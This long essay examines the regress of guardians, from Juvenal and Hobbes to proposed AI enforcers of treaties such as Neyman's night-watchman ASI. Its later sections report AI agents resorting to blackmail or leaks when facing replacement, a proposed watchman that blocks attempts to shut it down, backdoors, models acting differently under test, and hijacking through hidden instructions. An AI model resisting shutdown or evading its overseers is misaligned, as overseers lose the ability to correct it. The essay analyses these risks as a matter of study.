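# The regress of guardians when a machine enforces international security agreements

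## The old question of who guards the guardians

The regress of guardians is a problem in political thought about how to control those who hold power. People appoint a guard because they do not trust someone to behave well unwatched. But the guard can abuse the power that comes with the job, so it seems to need a guard too, and the chain has no obvious end. Writers usually state the problem with a line by the Roman poet Juvenal, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, or "who will guard the guards themselves?" They have asked it about kings, officials, police and company directors. It now also applies to a proposed new kind of guard called a machine enforcer, an AI system with authority to act against states that break a security agreement as well as report them.

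### From wives to rulers

Juvenal, writing in the late first or early second century CE, raised the question about marriage, not government. The speaker of his *Satire 6*, a long invective against Roman wives, repeats his old friends' advice to put on a lock and keep a wife indoors. He answers, in G. G. Ramsay's translation, "who will ward the warders?" The wife plans accordingly, he says, and begins with the guards. Earlier in the poem, a mother-in-law helps her daughter take a lover by dodging or bribing the husband's guards.

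A longer version of the passage survives in a manuscript that an Oxford undergraduate, E. O. Winstedt, found in 1899. In this version, the woman bribes her guards with sex, and they cannot report the offence because they share in it. Scholars still dispute whether Juvenal wrote the extra lines, and modern editors tend to treat even the three familiar lines as a later insertion.

The classicist Gellar-Goad, in *Who Will Watch the Watchers?*, complains that people who quote the line against overbearing governments have lost its context, a misogynist's fear that his wife will seduce the staff. That is a fair point about Juvenal, but the structure of the joke still applies to politics. The husband posts guards because he does not trust his wife, but the guards have desires of their own, and she has every reason to corrupt them first. A state that means to cheat on a treaty has the same reason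 to corrupt the inspectors first.

In Plato's *Republic*, written some five centuries before Juvenal, Socrates says that the guardians, the class that defends and rules his ideal city, are the last people who should get drunk and lose track of where they are. Glaucon agrees, saying it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) took this as the optimistic counterpart to Juvenal, the view that a city should be able to trust its rulers without oversight.

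Glaucon's remark is narrower, since it concerns drink. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, notes that a particle in the Greek stresses what follows from the meaning of the word "guardian". A guardian so drunk that he needs looking after is not doing a guardian's job. The remark does not address whether a sober and competent guardian might still abuse the post. Plato answers that question with the long education he prescribes for the guardians. People sometimes credit Plato with Juvenal's question as well, though no line in the *Republic* matches it.

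People were asking the question about rulers by the seventeenth century at the latest. In 1642 the English lawyer Henry Parker wrote in defence of Parliament's taking up arms against King Charles I. In a passage in Liberty Fund's *Henry Parker on Parliament’s role in limiting the power of Kings (1642)*, he gives a short history of government. People first agreed on laws and entrusted a magistrate with carrying them out, so that subjects would not injure one another. Then they found that the magistrate could turn tyrant, which was almost as deadly as having no magistrate. It was not difficult to write laws limiting a supreme governor, but it seemed almost impossible to find anyone who could interpret those laws and enforce them against him. Parker quotes the Latin at this point. He proposed Parliament for the role because it ruled with the consent of the people.

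Parker's version is harder to answer than Juvenal's. A husband can dismiss corrupt guards because he has authority over them, but nobody has authority over a supreme governor, and the officers who would normally carry out a law work for the governor.

By 1835 the Scottish philosopher James Mill was calling this the great problem of government. In the extract published by Liberty Fund as *James Mill on Who are to watch the watchmen?*, he answers that the people must appoint watchmen over those in power, and must themselves watch the watchmen through regular elections and a free press. Mill thought there was no other way. His answer turns the chain of guardians into a circle, because the people whom the government rules can also remove it.

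His son, John Stuart Mill, was more guarded about what such arrangements can do. *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) compares political checks to a bridle, which cannot direct a horse without a rider. If the officials who do the checking are as corrupt or negligent as those they check, and the public does not pay attention, even the best arrangements bring little benefit. Good arrangements still help a society make the most of whatever honesty and attention it has, and the public cannot check what it is not allowed to see. On this view, oversight can strengthen the effect of trustworthiness that already exists somewhere in the system, but cannot create it.

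### Why agreements between states are a special case

Both Mills were thinking of a single country, with courts, police and citizens who can vote a government out. States that sign a security agreement have none of these above them, nor any equivalent of the sovereign whom Thomas Hobbes thought necessary to make people keep their agreements. If one party breaks the agreement, the others can protest, retaliate or leave. What they can do jointly depends on what they have set up beforehand, and this joint work involves two tasks that are easy to confuse.

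Verification means finding out whether a party keeps an agreement, and enforcement means stopping or penalising a breach. The difference matters for the regress because the two tasks give a guard different powers to abuse. A dishonest inspector can hide or invent a breach, but somebody else still has to decide what to do about the report, whereas a dishonest enforcer can do the harm directly.

For nuclear weapons control, states have given the two tasks to different bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handles verification. It inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Where Article XII of its statute applies, inspectors have a right of access at all times to the places, data and people they need to account for nuclear material. The host state may insist that its own officials accompany them, provided this does not delay or impede the work.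 Inspectors report any non-compliance to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of member states. The board then calls on the offender to remedy the breach and reports it to all IAEA members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly.

The agency's own penalties are too slight to stop a state determined to build a bomb. It can cut off its technical assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and suspend a member's rights by a two-thirds vote of its General Conference.

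The statute also provides a check on the agency itself. The agency can hold nuclear material, and Article XII makes the inspectors responsible for checking that the agency keeps this material out of military use. But the inspectors are the agency's own staff, so a state that doubts the agency as a whole gains little from the provision.

The Charter of the United Nations makes the Security Council responsible for enforcement. The Council decides whether a threat to the peace exists. It may then order measures short of force, such as breaking off trade, communications or diplomatic relations, and if these are inadequate it may take military action by air, sea or land. All UN members agree to carry out its decisions. These powers are large but have two built-in limits.

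The UN Security Council has fifteen members, and any decision that is not merely procedural needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each of the five therefore holds a veto. The UN Charter obliges a state to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, but this rule does not extend to sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself.

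The Council is also limited by having no troops of its own. Under the Charter, member states are to supply them through special agreements, and a committee of the permanent members' chiefs of staff is to direct them. The states that enforce the rules are therefore among those the rules are meant to bind.

Iran is a recent example of how this works in practice. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. It has since let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the agency told its board on 1 September 2026 that it could not verify the status of the bombed sites or of the nuclear material connected with them. On 9 September the board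 voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. Iran's ambassador replied that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible".

Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, repeated the demand for access at a Council meeting on 27 October. Observers consider the referral largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions, according to an Agence France-Presse report of the meeting (*UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, Al-Monitor, 2026). On 19 November, Murphy reported for Reuters that the inspectors were still shut out (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

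The same procedure had a different result twenty years earlier. According to the Arms Control Association, after the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, then passed a series of resolutions imposing sanctions when Iran did not comply. The formal powers were the same in both years, but no permanent member blocked action in 2006, whereas two opposed even the referral in 2026.

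The case also shows a weakness in verification itself. Inspectors can enter only where the host state lets them in, so if it refuses, they can report little more than that they do not know. The United States is also in an awkward position, as party, accuser and part of the final authority in the same dispute. It took part in the bombing, co-sponsored the resolution against Iran, and can veto any measure that the Council might consider against it.

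The Security Council comes close to being a last guard, an overseer that no further overseer checks. It sends annual reports to the General Assembly, which considers them but has no power under the Charter to overrule the Council's decisions. The main restraint on the Council is the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members block both abuses and proper uses of the Council's power. A machine enforcer would be attractive because it could act on a breach without waiting for five governments to agree, but it would also remove the veto's check on abuse.

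### What kind of guard a machine would be

Explaining how a machine guard differs from an inspector or a council requires some AI vocabulary. A *model* is a program that turns an input, such as text or a satellite image, into an output, such as a report or a command to another machine. Its behaviour comes mostly from its *weights*, a very large collection of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the calculation influences the next. Programmers do not write out the rules for turning inputs into outputs.

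*Training* is the process that sets the weights. The developer repeatedly runs the model on many examples or tasks, scores its output, and has a computer adjust the weights slightly to improve the score. The developer chooses the examples and the scoring, but nobody chooses the individual weights, and nobody can yet fully predict from them how the model will act in situations unlike those in its training.

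Model weights are data, so an operator can duplicate them exactly. Each copy starts with the same abilities and defects as the original and will tend to go wrong in the same circumstances. This has no real parallel among human guards, because even inspectors from the same academy are different people.

*Alignment* is the degree to which a model's aims and behaviour match what the people responsible for it intend, including when nobody is checking. It is roughly the equivalent of good character in a human guard. Testers can look for it in ways they couldn't with a person, for instance by putting copies of the model through thousands of invented crises. But a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use, either because the real situation differs from the tests or because the model can distinguish tests from real use.

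A bribe would not work on a machine as it did on Juvenal's guards, but people train the machine, store its weights and supply the data it uses to judge whether a state has broken the rules. A government that wanted to escape enforcement could begin with those people, as the wife in the satire begins with her guards. The machine therefore seems to need overseers, who may be officials, governments or other machines.

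How much that helps depends on what the states must still take on trust. Trusting a guard in some respect means relying on it in that respect without a check. A government might have a second laboratory repeat an inspector's measurements, for example, and still trust the inspector to keep military secrets. Adding an overseer can replace one kind of trust with a check, but the states then rely on the overseer too. Must they trust each overseer they add in the way they declined to trust the machine? And can they arrange the overseers so that the chain ends?

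## Machines proposed as enforcers between states

Whether states can guard a machine enforcer depends on what they let it do. A machine enforcer is an AI system that the parties to a security agreement have authorised to act against a state when the system itself finds that the state has broken the agreement. The measures it takes can range from cutting off a laboratory's computing power to destroying missiles. If officials must approve each measure, they are the enforcers and the machine is their adviser or weapon. A machine that acts unless an official stops it in time is still an enforcer, because the measure goes ahead if the official does nothing.

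Suppose several states agree to scrap a class of missile, and one of them secretly builds a new launcher. An AI system that only verifies would spot the launcher in satellite images and report it to the other governments, which would then have to decide what to do. An enforcer would disable the launcher over its owner's objections. The cheating state's army might also use an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to buy parts. If that agent refused to place the order because the treaty forbids the launcher, it would restrain its own user and have no power over anyone else. The same model could do any of these jobs. A verifier becomes an enforcer when the parties connect it to something that can hurt a state and permit the system to use it.

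### What each proposal would let the machine do

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made an early proposal in his 2012 article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* The singularity is runaway growth in machine intelligence that would leave people unable to follow or control events. The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than a human. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and command a large force of robots. It would hold back technologies that threatened its mission, whoever was developing them. Its authority would extend to all governments, including those that had signed no agreement.

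Goertzel proposed building the restraints into the machine. The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against raising its own intelligence quickly, and against any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would stay open to suggestions that it had misread its goals, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It is hard to see who could stop it before then. Even the restraint based on majority opposition would depend on the Nanny's own estimate of what people would oppose.

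In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann object to concentrating so much power in one system. Writing for the Foresight Institute, a technology research group in California, they call a single AI ruler a "benevolent dictator" at best. They say that political philosophy advanced once people stopped asking who should rule and started asking whether there had to be a single ruler.

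One proposal deals with weapons that might one day be made using advanced nanotechnology, in which machines build things with atomic precision. A few people in a small laboratory could make such weapons, and the methods inspectors use on large nuclear sites would not find them. Monitoring on the scale required could easily become a tool of oppression. The proposal is therefore for a decentralised network of automated watchers that would show people only information that met criteria everyone had agreed on beforehand.

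The network would also maintain "an effective monopoly of force" and act on what it found to prevent an attack. The watchers would monitor one another and take immediate physical action against any that malfunctioned. A single faulty watcher could do little harm as long as enough of the others were sound. But because it would hold a monopoly of force, no outside party would have enough force to stop the network as a whole.

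To make such a system trustworthy, Peterson and colleagues want an open design and a simultaneous release by all the parties, which they think would require the least trust in any one institution's honesty. They warn that engineers could model the system long before anyone could build it, and that the first side able to build it might attack instead of waiting for the others. Even a state with no wish for war might strike first out of fear that its rival would. Peterson and colleagues see no simple answer to this problem.

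*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) returns to a single machine but gives it a narrower job. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI system well beyond human ability. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea of a night-watchman state, a minimal state that protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force. Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, suggests that a machine with a similar role could be the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China that averts a race to superintelligence. He assumes that developers will by then have largely worked out how to make AI systems trustworthy.

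The watchman would leave ordinary crime to national authorities and prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. In Neyman's example, it detects Russia preparing to invade Poland and tells Russia that the invasion will fail. If Russia goes ahead, it destroys the Russian weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman accepts that the powers might have to write exceptions into the treaty to get it signed, perhaps including one for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

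Some of the watchman's other duties go well beyond keeping the peace, such as blocking premature claims to outer space and stopping countries from using extortion in negotiations. These duties make its mandate much harder to keep narrow. Troops crossing a border are easy to recognise, but governments often disagree about whether a threat is extortion or ordinary bargaining. Neyman would have a panel of people or AI systems settle such ambiguities, or would instruct the watchman to work out what a fair bargain between the powers would be. If the watchman interprets its own rules, it gains the power to judge as well as to enforce.

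Two of the watchman's duties affect who could guard it. It would prevent anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that was not aligned with it, either by blocking the training or by auditing the new system. It would also prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures the states had agreed on when they created it. Neyman thinks these procedures should require a consensus of the major powers. A guard with powerful enemies needs this protection, but it also removes possible overseers. An AI able to catch the watchman in a subtle abuse would probably have to be about as capable, so the watchman could forbid it or vet it. If a government sincerely believed the watchman had gone wrong and tried to disconnect it, the watchman would block that government as it would an attacker, unless the other powers agreed to the shutdown.

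A commenter on Neyman's post doubted that states lack the means to bind themselves. The commenter argued that states could already threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who broke a promise, but don't, because they don't know what they want to commit to. The commenter saw more value in a machine that would carry out an agreement impartially and not use its surveillance for anything else. That may well be the best argument for a machine enforcer, but it depends on the machine's character, which Neyman takes as given.

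Neyman also sketches versions that split the work among several systems or between an American and a Chinese watchman, and one that relies on diplomacy alone. The diplomatic version would not meet the definition of a machine enforcer, because it could only persuade.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building the restraint into each state's own AI agents instead. A treaty-following agent carries out its government's instructions but refuses any action that would violate a particular treaty. The idea extends a proposal by O'Keefe and others for AI agents that refuse to break the law. A treaty-following military planning system might schedule troop movements but refuse to plan a deployment that the treaty forbids. It does not punish violations, and it restrains its government only while the government keeps using it.

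That government could switch the agent off, or give the forbidden task to a different agent or to people. The other parties would therefore need to confirm which agents it was using and for what. *Treaty-Following AI* says that states could verify compliance with less intrusive inspections than an ordinary agreement would need, provided that they can solve the technical and legal problems. The article also suggests that treaties might compel agents to act as well as constrain them, and mentions mutual defence commitments as a possible use. If a treaty obliged every party to resist an aggressor, and their armies ran on treaty-following agents, those agents would together act much like an enforcer.

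### How a machine guard differs from a human one

Peterson and colleagues list six ways people control those who act for them. They can choose the agent carefully, inspect its inner workings, limit what it may do, explain the request well, reward cooperation and monitor the results. Nobody can inspect an official's mind, so governments rely heavily on careful selection, monitoring, rewards and penalties. Several of the six methods work better or worse when the agent is a machine.

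Penalties may have little effect on an AI agent. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that an agent loyal to its government but indifferent to the law would break a treaty more readily than an official would. The agent has no assets for a foreign government to freeze and no career to lose when the political situation changes. It lacks the scruples that lead some officials to refuse an order, and it is less likely to tell the press afterwards. The article cites research in which people delegated tasks to human and machine agents, and the machines complied with requests to cheat much more often.

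Since bribes would not work on such a guard, a hostile state would try deception. The same article describes attackers who hijack AI agents with faked identities and certificates, or with instructions hidden in the material the agents read. An enforcer that depends on satellite images and sensor readings gives attackers many openings, and it might never detect that it had been corrupted.

Because a machine does not fear punishment, it is also harder to oversee. The threat of a later penalty helps an overseer control a guard it cannot watch all the time. Without that threat, the overseer has to catch abuse before or during the act, which requires closer supervision and the power to intervene at once. An overseer with that much power is itself more dangerous, so overseeing it matters more.

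Threats may even make a machine misbehave. *Treaty-Following AI* describes tests in which leading AI agents resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement, often despite direct commands not to. Replacement is about the strongest sanction anyone could hold over a machine enforcer, but if the enforcer had the same tendency, the sanction would give it a reason to act against its overseers.

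Exact copying helps overseers most before the machine goes into service, when each party could test its own copy. Later, the parties could compare the working system with their copies to see whether anyone had altered it. But a state that planned to cheat could also use its copy to rehearse a breach thousands of times until it found a version that the machine failed to detect, then carry out that version once. Copies also make poor overseers of one another, because a method that evades one will probably evade the rest, so adding more copies may add very little checking.

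Overseers can partly examine how the machine works. Peterson and colleagues point to seL4, the core of an operating system, which comes with a mathematical proof of its security. Even this proof rests on assumptions, such as an accurate description of the hardware. A large trained model is much harder to prove anything about, because nobody wrote out its rules. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, and states no longer need to take that part on trust. The rest could still hide a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. A government without the experts and equipment to examine the machine must also rely on another government's findings.

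The speed that makes a machine enforcer attractive also means that human overseers would often learn of a measure only after it was taken. That may be tolerable when they can reverse the measure, such as suspending a laboratory's access to computing. They could not reverse the destruction of a missile force, and a false alarm might start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent. States could appoint other machines that are fast enough to oversee the enforcer, but would then have to trust those machines. They could also require human approval for the gravest measures, which would sacrifice much of the speed. Neyman's watchman warns before it acts, which gives an overseer some time to step in, but mostly when the breach itself is slow, such as the massing of an army.

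Unlike a human guard, a machine enforcer is designed for its post, so the parties need to know who watched the people who trained it as well as who watches it now. The design stage also helps in one way, because suspicious governments can jointly check a single project before the machine has any power. Neyman wants the major powers first to agree on a document setting out the machine's duties, and then to have enough access to confirm that the developers trained it on that document and planted no backdoor. He thinks it reasonable to hope for about half of this, with the powers trusting the process "mostly but not entirely".

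The assurance lasts only while the system stays unchanged. Peterson and colleagues describe ThinThread, a monitoring system that William Binney started as a senior official at the US National Security Agency. It kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to link the person to serious crime. The programme ended just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its design could not stop the people in charge from eventually replacing it with a similar system that lacked those protections.

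Neyman wants his watchman to improve itself, or build stronger versions of itself, so that it can safely allow other AI systems to become more capable. After a few rounds, no government would have seen the training of the version in service, so the states would be relying on each version to have built the next one faithfully.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Nothing the United States and China have announced in their AI talks gives a machine authority over a state. Before their September meetings, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that nobody should expect a treaty. The think tank recommended more modest steps, including an emergency line and an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI. It also cited a Reuters report that Washington had floated the idea of asking American and Chinese AI companies to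 police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

The September summit in Washington produced no major breakthroughs, but it led to plans for an AI dialogue in November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The channel would not provide even verification, because each country would be reporting on its own models.

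Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed on one point about military AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI: "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

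*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. Public reports also don't make clear whether the separate AI dialogue took place in November as planned. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Read literally, the understanding is hard to reconcile with the most powerful kind of machine enforcer, because destroying another country's weapons is a major military action. The understanding might still let a machine take milder measures by itself, such as cutting off computing power, or recommend a strike for a person to approve. That person then becomes one of the guards, and presumably works for one of the governments concerned.

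Two of the more ambitious plans from outside government also rely on states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training. The coalition would track AI chips and verify how they are used, and dangerous research would be illegal.

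*AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets out the group's recommended "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing, but there would be no single global regulator. The summary says this is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. Without a global regulator, governments would still have to decide among themselves what to do about a state that cheated.

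## The regress argument, premise by premise

Governments that gave this decision to a machine would need some way of stopping the machine if it went wrong. That is where the regress of guardians begins. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A guard strong enough to enforce an agreement can abuse its strength.
2. A guard that can abuse its strength needs an overseer able to stop it.
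3. An overseer able to stop such a guard can abuse its own strength.
4. No chain of overseers is endless.
5. Therefore some guard that needs an overseer does not have one.

Suppose a machine enforcer polices a ban on one class of missile and can disable launchers in any member state. It could also disable launchers that the treaty allows, so the members set up a council that can shut it down or change its orders. The council could then switch the machine off to protect a member that is cheating, or use it against a rival, so the members create a court that can overrule the council. The judges might take bribes, so somebody must be able to remove them. Eventually the members run out of people, governments and machines to appoint. The last overseer has nobody above it, and if it is corrupt it may be able to undo the work of all the others.

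Premise 2 concerns only what a guard needs, so the argument shows only that nobody can meet the demand for an overseer every time it arises. It does not follow that the last guard will behave badly. People who accept the argument can tolerate the unmet demand or exempt at least one guard from it.

### Why the last power might have to be unlimited

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), did not require the guard at the top to have a guard of its own. He calls this guard the sovereign, the person or assembly with supreme power in a state. Chapter 20 warns that anyone who wants to reduce the sovereign's power must submit to a power that can limit it, "that is to say, to a greater". Chapter 29 says that the idea that the sovereign must obey the civil laws is one of those that destroy states. He argues that it sets a judge above the sovereign with the power to punish him.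 The judge is then a new sovereign, who for the same reason needs a third to punish him, "and so continually without end".

Hobbes had already made the argument in *De Cive*, published in 1642, the same year as Parker's defence of Parliament. In *The Rule of Law*, the philosopher Jean Hampton (1995) considers a passage from *De Cive* the best statement of the argument. Hobbes argues there that whoever sets limits on a ruler must have more power than the ruler. That greater power is either unlimited or subject to one greater still. The series ends at a power whose only limit is the combined strength of all the citizens.

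Hobbes, who had lived through the English Civil War, admits that people can imagine many bad consequences of unlimited power, but he thinks the lack of it is much worse, because it leads to a war of everyone against everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* presents his reasoning as a dilemma. Subjects who think their government has exceeded its limits might appeal to a further authority. If that authority is itself limited, people can challenge its ruling too, and no ruling is ever final. If it is unlimited, the subjects have only moved absolute power to a new place.

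The case for an unlimited guard is weaker when the subjects are states. Hobbes thought that independent states already lived in a condition of war, with "cannons planted against their neighbours round about". But he also observed, in chapter 13, that this causes less misery than a war among individuals would, because each ruler protects the work of his own subjects. States that refuse to create an unlimited guard keep the present system of inspectors, vetoes and occasional bombing. New weapons could make that system far more dangerous, which would strengthen Hobbes's case. States would still have to weigh that danger against the risk of an unlimited guard, and the regress argument doesn't show which is greater.

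The nineteenth-century legal theorist John Austin agreed with Hobbes that a limited sovereign is a contradiction in terms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* explains, Austin held that every law is a command from a sovereign, so a law limiting the sovereign would be a command to itself, and nobody can literally command himself. The United States is an obvious difficulty, since its constitution limits every branch of government. Austin answered that in such countries the people are sovereign, and that they limit their government without being limited themselves. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the people are also the ones who must obey, so on this account the commanders are commanding the commanders.

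Even if Austin was right, his argument concerns only legal limits. A ruler with no legal superior may still be too weak, or too afraid of a revolt, to do much harm. *The Very Idea of Popular Sovereignty* (Morris 2000) distinguishes authority, which gives people reasons to obey, from the power to influence events, and notes that a body can have the first without the second. Guards need watching because of their power. A treaty could place a machine enforcer under the authority of a dozen bodies, and it would still be the last guard if none of them could stop it.

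Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), kept the demand for an overseer but accepted that nobody could fully meet it. His sixth thesis is that man is an animal that needs a master, because his selfish impulses tempt him to exempt himself from laws he wants to bind everyone. The master can come only from the human race, so he needs a master too. Electing several masters does not help, since each will abuse his freedom if nobody above him can enforce the law. The highest master would have to be "just in himself, and yet a man". Kant thinks this cannot be fully achieved, and he compares human nature to crooked wood from which nobody can build anything perfectly straight.

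In his seventh thesis, Kant argues that no country can perfect its own constitution until states have lawful relations with one another. He proposes a league of nations with a united power to enforce its decisions. A machine could in principle be that power. It would not be human and need not have an animal's selfish impulses, so Kant's reason for thinking that every master needs a master does not directly apply to it. But people would choose its training and its orders, and even an unselfish machine can do great harm if it has a mistaken aim or bad data.

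### Where the reasoning gives way

All four premises could be true and the conclusion false, because the overseers might form a circle. Suppose the machine polices the states, the states elect the council, and the council controls the machine. There are only three guards, yet each has an overseer. James Mill closed his chain this way by having the people watch the watchmen, and Hurwicz later proposed a circle of guards.

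To rule out circles, the argument also needs the premise that no guard oversees itself, even through others. The conclusion then follows. If we move up from any guard to its overseer, then to that overseer's overseer, and so on, we never return to a guard we have already passed. Since the number of guards is finite, we must eventually reach one with no overseer.

Hobbes would defend the extra premise. He says that a sovereign who is subject to its own laws is subject only to itself, "which is not subjection, but freedom from the laws". This is a good objection to a circle in which one member controls the rest. If the machine could coerce the states into electing a compliant council, it would in effect be overseeing itself. The objection has much less force when the states can vote freely and the council can shut the machine down without its approval.

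Hobbes also wants to show that a single sovereign must stand above everyone, and the existence of an unguarded guard does not prove that. "Every guard has some overseer" does not entail "some overseer stands above every guard", just as everyone has a mother but nobody is the mother of everyone. Even if guards never oversee one another in a circle, there can be more than one guard at the top. If the United States and China each ran a watchman, there would be two chains of oversight, and neither government would be above the other.

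Morris finds three meanings in the word "ultimate". An ultimate authority may be the highest in a hierarchy, the one whose decisions allow no further appeal, or the one that can regulate all the others. Calling an authority the highest assumes that all authorities fit into a single ranking, but they may not. For example, a court with no weapons can have the last word on whether a state has broken a treaty, while a machine that commands all the weapons has the last word on nothing.

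Hobbes answers that two guards at the top will sooner or later disagree, with nobody to judge between them. He writes that "powers divided mutually destroy each other". Where separate bodies control taxation, military command and lawmaking, he sees three factions and no government. This warning may be sound, but it is a prediction about how divided power will work, and it does not show that one guard must stand above all the rest. James Madison, defending the American constitution, predicted the opposite.

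Premise 3 is also doubtful, at least if it means that an overseer must be as dangerous as the guard it checks. Stopping a machine may take far less power than the machine has, although Hobbes says that whatever limits a power must be a greater power. Suppose the enforcer's weapons work only while a council renews a code each week, and the council has no other control over them. A corrupt council could disable the weapons but not aim or fire them, so it could do less damage than a corrupt machine. If each overseer in a chain can do less harm than the one below it, the states may reach one so weak that they can reasonably leave it unguarded.

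Hobbes could reply that the council is the real sovereign, because the machine acts only with its permission. This is partly right, since the council can end enforcement, but it cannot tell the machine whom to attack. More seriously, a council that can stop enforcement can also shield a country that is cheating, which is a great deal of power if that country is building a weapon that could win a war. The code that ends enforcement also has to work when the machine has gone wrong, and such a machine might bypass it or threaten the people who hold it.

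Premise 1 looks the safest of the four, since almost any measure that can hurt a guilty state can also hurt an innocent one. It is less clear that every guard with that power needs an overseer. A library does not post a guard over the clerk who can suspend a borrower's card, although the clerk could misuse that power. The need for an overseer depends on how likely abuse is, how much harm it would do and whether anyone could undo that harm.

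Premise 4 holds at any given moment because the number of people and machines is finite. Over time, though, a chain of overseers can continue indefinitely, since each new government can investigate the one before it and will face investigation by the next. This may restrain officials who fear disgrace, but the review always comes after the act. The prospect of a later penalty may not deter a machine, and a review cannot undo the deaths caused by a mistaken strike.

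### Rules that limit an office

Hobbes and Austin both assume that a limit on power must be an order from somebody higher up. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the rules that create an office can also limit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a queen, Regina, who may make laws about anything except religion. On Hart's view, a decree of hers about religion is void because her office gives her no power to make it, just as a private citizen has no power to declare war. The rules that define her office exist because officials accept them and use them as a common standard. The chain therefore stops at a shared practice, and no person has to stand above the queen.

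Hobbes's best answer is that a rule does nothing until somebody interprets, applies and enforces it, so whoever has the final say on these controls the rule. Hampton finds three grounds for this in *Leviathan*: no wording is clear to everybody, no wording settles in advance every case it might apply to, and people who stand to lose by even a clear rule will argue for a different reading. Regina could order every shop to close on Sundays and say that she only wanted people to have a common day of rest. In a 1717 sermon before the English king, Bishop Hoadly said that the true lawgiver is whoever has "an ultimate authority to interpret" the laws.

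This answer proves less than it seems to. Some limits leave little to interpret, such as the rule that restricts a Mexican president to one term. Interpreters can also misread a rule, so what it requires can differ from what they say it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of New Zealand, where the courts may not strike down a law for exceeding constitutional limits. Parliament interprets those limits itself and by most accounts respects them. A body can therefore keep to a rule that nobody enforces against it. But New Zealanders are still trusting a guard, because they rely on their legislators' good sense and on political pressure.

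According to *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government*, *Leviathan* leaves open another way out of Hobbes's dilemma. A complex system such as the American one may avoid the dilemma if its rules are determinate enough to govern how it works. The power to enforce a decision must then go with the authority to make it. That condition is hard to meet with a machine enforcer, because the machine has the weapons even if the treaty gives a council the authority to decide that it must stand down.

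Hart's reply has a further weakness when a machine holds the office. A human ruler's void decree has no effect because judges refuse to apply it and officials refuse to carry it out. If a machine with its own weapons attacks a site outside its mandate, lawyers can call the attack void, but that will not undo the damage.

Engineers could try to turn the legal limit into a physical one, for instance by making the weapons useless after a certain date or outside a certain region. This will be much harder when the machine has to interpret the limit. For example, a treaty might forbid attacks on civilian sites, and the machine might classify a data centre that serves both hospitals and an army as military. It could then attack the data centre without anyone having tampered with its rules.

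### Rulers who depend on the ruled

Hampton looked for the limit in the ruler's dependence on other people. According to *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012), she argued in an earlier book that Hobbes's own views on psychology and ethics give all subjects a right of self-defence that they cannot give up. Subjects who keep this right must also be able to judge whether obedience still protects them. The ruler is then more like an agent they have hired than a master who owns them, and has power only while enough of them keep obeying. Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary of Hobbes, had seen this danger and called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism".

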